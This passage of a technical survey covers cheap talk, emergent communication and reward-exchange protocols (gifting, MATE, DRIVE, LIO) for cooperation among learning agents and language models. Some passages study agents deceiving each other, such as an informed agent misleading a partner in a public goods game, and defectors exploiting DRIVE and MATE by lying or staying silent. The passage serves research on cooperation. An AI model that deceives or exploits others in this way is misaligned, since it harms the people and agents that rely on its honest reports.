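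The two arguments differ partly in when the speaker decides. Aumann is right that the message reveals nothing if players choose their moves before they speak. But if they speak first, saying "I will hunt" to a trusting listener changes the speaker's own best move. A learner that adjusts its messages and moves together over thousands of games fits neither case exactly.

Some evidence suggests that even very little talk helps in a stag hunt. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) cites an experiment in which cooperation between language models rose from 0% to 48.3% when they could exchange a single word.

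### Information and bargaining

Besides promising a move, messages can report a fact about the world or help players bargain over how to play an ongoing game.

Senders can easily share information with receivers when their interests coincide. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or B, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Each earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the receiver guesses, each earns 0.5 on average. If they use a code with one symbol for each state, each earns 1.

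When interests differ somewhat, only coarse messages survive. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this in 1982 for a sender who observes a number $\theta$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a receiver who then picks an action $y$. The receiver wants $y$ to equal $\theta$, and the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$. In equilibrium the sender can only reveal which of $N$ intervals contains the number, where

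$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

With a bias $b$ of 0.05, there can be at most three intervals. With 0.1 there can be two, and from 0.25 upwards only one, which is babbling. At a bias of 0.1, a sender that could name exact numbers would always name one 0.1 too high, and the receiver would learn to correct for it. But the sender can honestly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so senders on either side of the boundary have no reason to lie. Misaligned rewards therefore limit how much agents can tell each other, even when the channel could carry more.

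Bargaining depends on the game continuing. A promise about next month's catch is still cheap talk, but the other players can see whether the speaker kept it and respond. The threat of that response sustains cooperation, as it does among grim trigger players who never speak. Talk can help the players choose among the many equilibria of a repeated game.

Cheap talk can also help selfish learners decide who should give way. Garrido-Merchán analyses a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield. The total payoff is 9.33 when both players randomise independently, and 10.5 in the best equilibrium where a shared random signal recommends a move to each. Full cooperation would yield 12, but no equilibrium reaches it unless the game changes. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a shared signal does not help, because each player does better by defecting than by following a recommendation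 to cooperate.

### Learners that left the channel unused

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), an early test with deep learning, gave selfish agents a binding channel and a non-binding one. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

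On the proposal channel, each agent saw the division the other offered, and the environment carried out that division if the agent accepted. On the other channel, agents exchanged non-binding strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When only this second channel was open, agents could not see each other's proposals and had to decide whether to accept based on the symbols.

| Agents trained on | No channel | Symbols only | Both channels |
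|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The sum of both rewards | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The numbers are fractions of the highest joint reward available. Selfish agents that could exchange only symbols did no better than agents with no channel. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one of them, chosen at random, took all the items. When they could see each other's proposals, they learned to make concessions and divide the items roughly equally.

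Agents with a common reward learned to use the symbols almost perfectly, which suggests that the obstacle for selfish agents was their conflicting interests rather than the difficulty of learning the symbols. The task was not a prisoner's dilemma but a one-off bargaining problem with private information, in which both agents wanted a deal and disagreed about its terms. Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents might use the symbols if the same pair met repeatedly and could punish lies.

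Repetition alone was not enough in Cleanup and Harvest, the two grid worlds where agents have to clean a river or spare some apples. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018), every agent sent a symbol at each step, and all the others saw it at the next step. When the agents learned what to send from their own game reward, listeners' actions had almost no connection with the symbols.

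The researchers then added a reward for influence. After each message $m$, the speaker received

$$c = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid m, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

The first term inside the brackets is the probability that listener $j$ takes each action $a_j$, given its observation $s_j$ and the message actually sent. The second is the average of that probability over the messages the speaker might have sent instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and it is zero if the listener ignores the message.

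With this reward, agents learned faster and collected more apples in total for most of training. In Cleanup, they did best when the part of the network that chose messages was trained on the influence reward alone. Listeners still chose their moves to maximise their own reward, so they had no reason to follow a message that didn't help them. Listeners that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

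Garrido-Merchán calls the influence reward a device for selecting an equilibrium. Babbling remains possible, because a speaker whose listeners ignore every message has no influence, whatever it sends. The extra reward makes learners less likely to settle on babbling, but it comes from the designer, so the speakers are no longer playing for the original payoffs alone.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from solving the dilemma. In a related experiment without a message channel, Jaques and colleagues rewarded one agent for influencing others through its movements. It learned to stand still unless it was heading for an apple, so when it moved, a neighbour could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view. Such signals help agents find food more efficiently but carry no information about who will do the cleaning.

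### Messages in a true dilemma

*Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) reported a result that seems to contradict the theory. Two policy-gradient learners played a public goods game in which each put all or none of its 4 coins into a pool, which was then multiplied by a factor $f$. At $f = 1.5$ this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 3. The same agents also trained at $f = 0.5$, where defecting dominates, and at 2.5 and 3.5, where cooperating dominates.

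In the dilemma, agents that knew $f$ cooperated 2% of the time without messages and 32% with them. Defecting still earned exactly 1 coin more after any message, so purely selfish learners should have stopped cooperating. These learners were not purely selfish, because the researchers had added terms to their training objectives to get them to use the channel. The speaker's term favoured informative messages, and the listener's favoured letting messages change its action. A listener trained this way gives up some reward to respond to messages.

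Results from the other games point to the same explanation. Messages raised cooperation from 0% to 8% at $f = 0.5$, where cooperating helps nobody, and lowered it from 100% to 93% at $f = 2.5$, where cooperating is better for everyone. The drop was larger with three players, from 95% to 33% at $f = 3.5$, where cooperating is still the dominant choice. The messages seem to have made behaviour less sensitive to payoffs in general, which happened to look like an improvement in the dilemma.

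Orzan and colleagues then made the agents uncertain which game they were in by adding noise to the value of $f$ they observed. When both agents were slightly uncertain and kept a statistical model of the values they had seen, messages raised cooperation in the dilemma from 16% to 65%. Better information cannot explain this, because two agents that pooled their noisy readings would recognise the dilemma more often, and a selfish agent that recognises it defects. The researchers leave the effect for later work.

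The result is easier to interpret when only one agent was uncertain. With messages from the informed agent, an uninformed agent that had no statistical model of the possible games went from cooperating 36% of the time in the dilemma to 96%. The informed agent cooperated only 17% of the time. It gains from its partner's contribution at every value of $f$, so it always has a reason to encourage one. The uninformed agent had little reason to resist, because the experiment used values of $f$ at which contributing and keeping the coins pay the same on average. With a statistical model, the uninformed agent was harder to deceive and cooperated 64% of the time.

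The model in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does not push agents to listen in this way. Its 2,500 agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma and tend to copy more successful neighbours. Each agent may send a cooperative signal before playing. Some strategies cooperate only with agents that signal, but others send the signal and defect anyway. When any agent could meet any other, the signal alone did not protect cooperators from these defectors. Cooperation failed completely, and random experimentation with strategies raised it only slightly. Cooperation persisted on networks where each agent had about four neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters there.

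### A signal that cannot lie

The outlook is better when a message is a true report. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two foragers that start beside a small food source and don't know about a richer one some distance away. Each forager explores at a rate that stays fixed during a game, and between games it adjusts that rate in small steps if doing so raises its payoff. Foragers at the same source split the food.

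The two foragers would often earn the most in total if one stayed and the other explored, but they end up both exploring or both staying. In one example, two explorers earn 9,357 in total, while a stayer and an explorer earn 11,082. But both foragers ended up exploring from 83% of starting points.

Wolfe and Plotkin then let each forager know when the other has found the rich source, and switch to a different exploration rate from then on. In the example, the only remaining Nash equilibrium is for both to explore until one succeeds, after which the other stays at home. It yields 11,362, more than any outcome without the signal. The signal created a better equilibrium, rather than just selecting an existing one, because it let the foragers make their behaviour depend on an event they could not otherwise observe.

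The signal removes the problem more often when both foragers stand to gain. In cases where both explored, it worked 45% to 100% of the time if each would be better off at another stable outcome, depending on how far ahead they looked, but only 8% to 29% of the time if the total would rise but one forager would lose. It never worked where both stayed at home, because neither reached the distant source to send it.

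The signal is automatic, so this is not quite cheap talk. Based on the example's numbers, foragers free to lie would do so. If one sent the signal at the very start, its partner would stay at home and earn at most 5,000, the value of having the small source to itself throughout. The pair earns 11,082 in total, so the liar would get at least 6,082, compared with 5,681 from honest signalling. The better equilibrium therefore depends on something that prevents false signals.

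### Language models that can already talk

Language models start with a shared language and habits learned from human writing. In the experiments below, they do not update their weights during the game, so nothing trains them to stop trusting each other.

Yao and colleagues had pairs of models share a limited stock of resources that each needed for its private projects. Each model could send up to five messages before both bought at the same time, and each pair played four rounds. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both earned nothing. The table shows their joint reward as a share of the maximum possible.

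| Highest joint reward, as a share of what each could earn alone, added together | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (scarcity) | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 100% (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Under scarcity, the models avoided asking for too much in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% with it. The gain is large, but there were few runs without talk, and they paired each model only with itself.

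But this is mainly a coordination problem. Once two models have agreed on a division that uses up the stock, a model that takes more than its agreed share of a scarce resource gets nothing, so it has a selfish reason to keep its word. Talk helped even when the models' goals did not conflict, because they still had to settle on compatible plans. Pairs fell short because they conversed poorly, for example by sticking to an early proposal, splitting everything equally when another division yielded more, or losing track of what they had agreed.

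GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a true dilemma. Five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. An agent that takes one ton more keeps all of it, but next month's stock is two tons smaller for everyone. Two other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

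The researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had kept the resource from collapsing in more than 10% of runs. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22% more. When they could talk, agents agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable catch, and 54% of what they said was negotiation.

Two other results suggest that discussion did more than help agents resist temptation. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock declined, groups survived four months longer on average. Many agents seem to have overfished because they had not worked out the consequences, so discussion may have helped partly because one of the agents did the calculation.

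Talk also gave limited protection against an agent instructed to be selfish. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four copies of GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the share of runs that lasted the full twelve months fell from 53% to 33%.

These models date from 2024. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery and found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the hint about overfishing, while small ones failed without it. The study did not repeat the comparison with and without discussion.

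### Why the results conflict

| Study | Game | Agents | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | One-off bargaining with private values | Learning | None for selfish agents |
| Jaques and colleagues | Dilemmas over many steps | Learning | Almost none until influence earned a reward |
| Orzan and colleagues | One-round dilemma, mixed with easier games | Learning, with a push to use messages | Cooperation rose from 2% to 32% |
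| Song and colleagues | One-round dilemma | Copying successful neighbours | Little or none when everyone could meet |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Who explores and who stays | Adjusting exploration rates | A true signal removed some bad equilibria |
| Yao and colleagues | Coordination over scarce resources | Fixed language models | Efficiency rose from 18.0% to 63.2% |
| Piatti and colleagues | Repeated commons dilemma | Fixed language models | Less overuse |

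As the theory predicts, the largest gain came where agents had a selfish reason to keep an agreement, and messages in the one-round dilemmas helped only when the designers had rewarded agents for responding to them or when a network kept cooperators together.

The type of agent also matters. Cao and colleagues' selfish learners started with meaningless symbols and never gave them a meaning, even though the agents had some interests in common. Language models start with words that already have meanings. They may also keep promises that a learner would abandon after enough rounds of training on its own reward. None of these experiments separates the two effects. Doing so would require language models that talk in a one-round dilemma while continuing to learn from their own payoffs.

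### People who chat before a repeated game

Experiments with people can at least hold the type of agent fixed. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024), 132 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another. Mutual cooperation paid each player 90 points a round, and mutual defection paid 80. When only one player defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 70 in some groups and 0 in others. Some pairs could chat freely for 60 seconds before the first round.

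| Payoff to a lone cooperator | Cooperated in the first round, no chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 51% | 97% |
| 0 | 22% | 78% |

Cooperation was already an equilibrium in all four conditions. Suppose players choose between grim trigger and always defecting. Over an average game of four rounds, two grim-trigger players earn 360 each, two defectors earn 320 each, and a defector who meets a grim-trigger player earns 340. The choice is therefore a stag hunt. When a lone cooperator gets 0, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is at least 80% likely to cooperate. In the first game, the students' average estimate of this likelihood was 35% without chat and 85% with it.

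The payoffs also meet Aumann's condition, since a defector earns 20 points more against a partner who trusts the promise. The chat still worked, which favours Farrell's view, although people may also simply dislike breaking their word. Trust wore off somewhat. When a lone cooperator got 0, first-round cooperation after a chat fell from 87% in the first game to 70% in the fifth.

Andres also cites a parallel experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, who changed how much future rounds counted. Once defection was the only equilibrium, the benefit of talking faded.

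## Gifts and tokens passed between learners: gifting, MATE and DRIVE

Several research groups have let agents give each other reward, because a reward-maximising learner always responds to a change in its reward, whereas it can learn to ignore a message. In gifting, each agent decides when to give. In two later methods, MATE and DRIVE, a fixed protocol determines when agents exchange reward and how much.

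### Why gifts cannot rescue a single round

With gifting, agent $i$ chooses a gift $g_i \ge 0$ along with its ordinary move, and the other $N-1$ agents split the gift equally. In the zero-sum version, the giver pays the full amount. If $u_i(s)$ is the agent's payoff in the original game when the players' moves are $s$, its new payoff is

$$u_i(s) - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j.$$

Gifts given and received cancel out across the group, so they are side payments and leave welfare unchanged.

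Wang and colleagues prove that such gifts add no pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomising, to any one-round game. If the agent's own move and everything the others do stay fixed, giving a gift of $g$ lowers the agent's payoff by exactly $g$. Each move with a gift is therefore strictly dominated by the same move without one, so nobody gives in equilibrium. The payoffs are then those of the original game, so any equilibrium with gifting was already an equilibrium without it. Every pure equilibrium of the original game also remains one, because no player gains by changing its move and adding a gift only lowers its payoff. The same reasoning covers players who randomise, since no equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action.

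In the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose the two players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and give a gift of size $\gamma$ with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The first player expects

$$1 + 2q - p - \gamma a + \gamma b.$$

The slope in $p$ is still $-1$, and the slope in $a$ is $-\gamma$, so a gradient learner learns to stop both cooperating and giving.

The gift fails because the recipient keeps it whichever move it makes. In a repeated game, an agent can give or withhold gifts in response to earlier behaviour, and Wang and colleagues note that this may create new equilibria.

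### Gifts in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, joint hunting is already an equilibrium, so gifts only have to make it easier to reach. Each agent could hunt or forage, with or without giving a gift. Wang and colleagues first studied the effect of gifts by starting pairs of agents from a grid of policies and following the exact payoff gradients to see where each pair ended up.

With a payoff of −6 for hunting alone and a gift of 10, more starting points led to joint hunting than in the game without gifts. Repeating the calculation for gifts from 1 to 20 and payoffs of −2, −6 and −10 showed that gifts enlarged this basin of attraction at every risk level, and that larger gifts enlarged it more.

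They then compared deep Q-networks with and without gifts of 10, again in 1,024 runs per game. These networks had to learn the payoffs from experience.

| Game | Hunted together without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (−10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
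| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest, although about four in five pairs there still ended up foraging. The small drop at low risk could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. In further runs, the gift had to be larger when the risk was higher to have an effect.

Giving is temporary, as the proof predicts. In one run, the agents began with a strong tendency to give, but gradually stopped and ended up hunting together without gifts.

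Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the partner's risk. This is hard to reconcile with their model, in which an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift raises both payoffs equally, so it doesn't change the gradient that determines the recipient's next update. For learners that follow the exact gradient, any effect must come from the payoff the giver loses by giving.

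To see how this cost can help, suppose both agents hunt 70% of the time at medium risk and attach a gift of 10 to half of their moves. Before gifts, hunting earns $-6 + 8 \times 0.7 = -0.4$ and foraging earns 1. Without gifting, both agents would drift towards foraging, because 70% is below the threshold of 7/8.

With gifting, each agent's own giving lowers its average payoff by 5. Hunting without giving now beats the average by about 4.6, and foraging without giving beats it by about 6.0. A policy-gradient learner weights these advantages by how often it takes each action, and it hunts without giving 35% of the time and forages without giving 15% of the time. Its parameter for hunting without giving therefore rises at a rate of 1.6, compared with 0.9 for foraging without giving. As the agents stop giving, the share of hunting rises above 7/8, and they go on to settle on hunting together.

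Costly gifts thus strengthen whichever plain action an agent already prefers. This favours hunting overall, because many pairs that initially hunt more than half the time would otherwise fall short of the threshold.

The deep Q-networks do not follow these slopes, so the explanation may not apply to them, but their results are broadly similar. With gifts, 19% to 22% of pairs hunted together at each of the three risk levels, whereas results varied widely across the levels without gifts. Gifting seems to have made the outcome less sensitive to the payoffs, much as messages did in Orzan and colleagues' public goods experiment.

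### Gifts in Harvest

Gifting originally came from a sequential dilemma. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten deep Q-learners in Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby. Agents could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which split a gift of 1 among all agents in its range, and tried three rules for paying for it:

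- **Zero-sum:** The giver loses what it gives.
- **Fixed budget:** Each agent has 40 units per episode that it can only give away.
- **Replenishable budget:** An agent gains 1 unit to give away for every two apples it collects.

Under the two budget rules, gifts cost the giver nothing and add reward to the game.

Agents without gifting did well at first, but then began to overharvest, and their returns fell sharply between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They recovered by tagging each other more often, which kept the number of active harvesters low enough for the apples to regrow. Agents with either gifting budget went through the same slump. Agents with zero-sum gifting avoided it and reached their final returns around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

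Part of the advantage came from agents trying to avoid giving. Deep Q-learners begin by acting at random, so they often fired the gifting beam by accident and lost reward if another agent was in range. Removing that agent first with the tagging beam avoided the loss. Since both beams had the same range, zero-sum agents learned to aim the tagging beam before overharvesting became a problem. For most of the slump, they fired it about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, but far more accurately.

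Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of restraint. They saved agents at different stages of training and tested them with both beams disabled. Zero-sum agents saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone, but with more training they also became greedy.

Giving fell towards zero under all three rules, and all groups eventually reached similar returns. Gifting therefore changed how agents learned but did not create a lasting exchange. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting exchange would require agents to recognise those that accept gifts without returning them, which their agents could not do because they could not tell each other apart.

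The benefit has not carried over reliably to other games. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested gifting with Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifting soon stopped giving and settled on mutual defection. In a repeated low-risk stag hunt, they did not learn to hunt in response to a partner that hunted. Each setting had only 15 runs.

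### MATE

Selfish agents stop giving because they can keep the reward. *Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange*, or MATE, takes this decision away from them. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a protocol that all agents run after every step of the game:

1. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as expected. In the main version, it calculates $r + \gamma V' - V$, where $r$ is its reward, $V$ the value it had expected from its old situation, $V'$ the value it expects from its new one, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.
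2. If the result is zero or more, it sends a token worth $x$ to every neighbour.
3. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It answers with $+x$ if the result is zero or more, and with $-x$ otherwise.
4. Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest answer it received to its reward, and learns from the total.

For an agent that received tokens $x_j$ and answers $y_j$ from its neighbours, the total is

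$$\hat r = r + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j.$$

Using the lowest answer means that one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise an agent, even if everyone else is satisfied.

Unlike a zero-sum gift, a token is new reward that is not deducted from the sender's. The protocol can add up to $2x$ per agent at each step, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this fundamentally changes the game.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out how the tokens change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. For the standard matrix, the result is:

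| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + 2x, 2 + 2x | x, 3 − x |
| **Defect** | 3 − x, x | 1, 1 |

Two cooperators send each other tokens and answer positively, so each gains $2x$. A lone defector sends a token because it is doing well, but the cooperator is still doing poorly after receiving it and answers with a penalty.

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if the token $x$ is above 1/3, and to a defector if $x$ is above 1. A token between these values turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a larger one makes cooperation dominant. MATE can therefore create a better equilibrium, which gifting cannot do in a single round.

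The table is a simplification because it assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens. An agent that has come to expect mutual defection will sometimes do no worse than expected in a step, and under the protocol it then sends a token. The case for MATE therefore depends more on experiments than on the table.

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times with a token value of 1. They measured efficiency using only the game's rewards, so the tokens did not inflate it.

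**Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Each episode had 150 rounds, with 3 subtracted from every payoff in the standard matrix. MATE was among the most efficient methods, along with LIO and LOLA, which both account for how the other agent learns. Ordinary selfish learners and agents with zero-sum or replenishable gifting ended in mutual defection. So did a version of MATE that compared each reward only with the agent's past average and ignored expected future rewards.

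In the Coin game, an agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes and loses 2 when another agent takes a coin of its colour. MATE was the most efficient method with both two and four agents, and its agents took the highest share of coins in their own colour. Gifting did no better than random play with two agents and worse than random play with four.

In Harvest with six agents, the main version of MATE, LIO, gifting and ordinary selfish learning were similarly efficient. With twelve agents, competition for apples was stronger. Returns stayed high under the main version of MATE, but under the other learning methods they rose at first and then gradually fell as agents attacked each other more.

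Kölle and colleagues' quantum learners also cooperated when they used MATE. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated in over 87% of rounds. Kölle and colleagues did not test MATE in their version of Harvest, where the quantum learners often did worse than a random policy.

### How large a token should be

The payoff table gives a minimum for the token but no maximum, and large tokens also caused problems in experiments. Phan and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In Coin with four agents, only a token of 1 led to more efficient results than LIO or random play. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move away and took the coins alone. In Harvest, a token of 4 made it more profitable for agents to stand near each other and exchange tokens than to collect apples.

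The best token value also varies with the game and the number of agents. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found that a token of 1 failed in a version of Coin with smaller rewards. With more agents, 1.5 worked better than 1, and the range of suitable values narrowed. Pairs with equal tokens (both 1 or both 2) also cooperated more than a pair in which one agent used 1 and the other used 2.

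The MEDIATE method starts each agent with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it as the agent's estimates of future reward change. The agents then average their tokens through a procedure that keeps each agent's value private. In the prisoner's dilemma tested by Kölle and colleagues, this produced tokens of around 0.7 and mutual cooperation in 73% to 83% of rounds. A fixed token of 1 did slightly better, but a fixed value has to be chosen in advance.

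### DRIVE and rewards that change

A fixed token becomes a problem if rewards change during training. If all payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma double, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the token needed to make cooperation the better reply to a defector rises from 1 to 2. If payoffs shrink, the same token may become too strong. Rescaling each learner's returns to a standard size does not solve this. Altmann and colleagues point out that selfish learners still move toward defection.

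Their alternative, *Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange*, or DRIVE, replaces the token with a difference in rewards. An agent $i$ that did at least as well as expected sends its latest reward, $u_i$, to its neighbours. Neighbour $j$ subtracts this from its own recent average, $\bar u_j$, and sends back

$$d_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i.$$

Agent $i$ adds the lowest answer it receives to its reward and subtracts the lowest answer it gives:

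$$\hat u_i = u_i + \min_j d_{ij} - \min_j d_{ji}.$$

A missing answer counts as zero. Suppose a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma keeps exploiting a cooperator. The defector reports a reward of 3, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, answers −3. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 3. Against a cooperator, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, the player earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Altmann and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes dominant.

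This holds exactly only when one agent keeps exploiting the other. When only one of two agents sends a report, the formula replaces that agent's reward with the other's average. After a long run of mutual cooperation, that average is close to 2, so a player who defects once also gets about 2 and neither gains nor loses in that round. The penalty appears only as repeated defections pull the partner's average down.

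Between two agents, DRIVE transfers reward from one to the other and leaves the total unchanged. In larger groups, the total can increase. If one agent exploits two others, each receives full compensation, but the defector loses only the larger of the two amounts, and the protocol supplies the smaller.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales the differences between them, while adding the same amount to all rewards leaves the differences unchanged. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation remains dominant in their simplified prisoner's dilemma after either change. They also prove that neither change affects policy-gradient learners that rescale their returns in every round of training.

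The DRIVE experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds each. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE performed similarly, though DRIVE was slightly more cooperative in four-agent Coin and MATE was slightly more cooperative in Harvest.

The researchers then changed the rewards in four ways.

| Change in rewards | DRIVE | MATE with a token of 1 |
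|---|---|---|
| Steady rise to five times the original size | Little affected | Held up only in Harvest |
| Decay to about 2% of the original size | Little affected | Cooperated much less |
| Ten times the original size, rising in steps | Little affected | Cooperated much less |
| Shrinking waves | Brief dips, then recovery | Cooperated much less and did not recover from dips |

In some of these tests, MATE did worse than ordinary selfish learning. DRIVE dipped briefly when the waves reduced reward differences almost to zero, so cooperating and defecting earned nearly the same reward. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MATE because Altmann and colleagues did not include MEDIATE, which adjusts its tokens. They also changed every agent's reward in the same way. If only one agent's sensor failed, reward differences would no longer reflect who had exploited whom.

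They also measured payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest with the tagging beam. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step if both held back and 0.06 if neither did. A lone defector earned 0.9, mostly by keeping the other agent out of the game. This version is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Guo and colleagues' results suggested something closer to a stag hunt. Methods that raise returns in different versions of Harvest may be solving different problems.

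### Does it pay to follow the protocol?

MATE and DRIVE both depend on agents penalising themselves. A defector has to report that it is doing well, accept a negative answer and learn from the reduced reward. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, it can avoid the penalty by sending nothing.

The next table shows one player's payoff when the MATE token is worth 1. As in the earlier matrices, tokens and transfers count as real reward.

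| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| MATE | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MATE, defectors send nothing | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| DRIVE | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| DRIVE, defectors send nothing | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If an agent sends no reports under DRIVE, the game reverts to the original prisoner's dilemma. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent defector gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in their analysis, the exchange adds nothing when both players cooperate, so a silent defector gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. They acknowledge that no method based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

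If defectors stay silent under MATE, the resulting game is a stag hunt. Defecting silently against a cooperator earns 3, while cooperating and exchanging tokens earns 4. Cooperating earns more only because of the added tokens. An agent that cared only about rewards from the game would compare 3 for defecting with 2 for mutual cooperation, and defect.

Lying is another problem for DRIVE. An agent that answers a report with −10 when the true difference is −3 takes an extra 7 from the sender and adds it to its own reward. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that false answers could lead to unjustified penalties. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward, but it cannot protect an agent from another neighbour's exaggerated answer.

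Altmann and colleagues analysed these cases without running experiments. Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that broke the rules in one of three ways: it ignored the protocol completely, sent no tokens of its own, or sent tokens but ignored the answers. In four-player Coin, all three reduced efficiency, and ignoring the protocol completely reduced it most, but the group still did better than ordinary selfish learners. In twelve-player Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, a single rule-breaker made no noticeable difference.

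These tests show that a group can tolerate one faulty agent, but they don't show whether an agent benefits from breaking the rules, because Phan and colleagues report results for the group and not the rule-breaker's own rewards. The researchers also decided which agent would break the rules and how, so the agents could not learn to do so. A stronger test would let every agent learn whether to send tokens and whether to count the answers, and would measure each agent's success by its rewards from the game alone.

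Lost messages are a milder problem, because they don't systematically favour defectors. Phan and colleagues tested this by making each attempt to send or receive a message fail with a probability of up to 80%. In four-player Coin, cooperation declined once 10% of attempts failed, but even at 80%, at least half of the coins agents collected were their own colour. The share under LIO was between 30% and 40%. In Harvest, failure rates up to 40% had little effect on MATE. At 80%, its performance dropped sharply and rewards became less equal than under random play, but it still did better than the other methods on the remaining measures.

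## Incentives learned for their effect on another agent's learning

An agent that gives another agent reward for cooperating loses that reward immediately, but the incentive works only once the recipient has learned from it, which can take many episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, so it treats giving as a pure loss. This helps explain why agents stop giving when gifts are among their ordinary actions.

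*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which agents account for the delayed effect of their payments. The giver calculates how a payment changes the recipient's next update, and how that update changes the giver's own reward.

### How LIO learns what to pay

A LIO agent has a policy and a separate incentive function. The policy chooses the agent's moves and learns from all the reward the agent receives, including payments from others. The incentive function is a second neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and sets a payment to each of those agents between zero and a fixed maximum. Unlike an unconditional gift, these payments can depend on what the others do, so the agent can pay for cooperation and withhold payment for defection.

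Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its game reward plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy on this total.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
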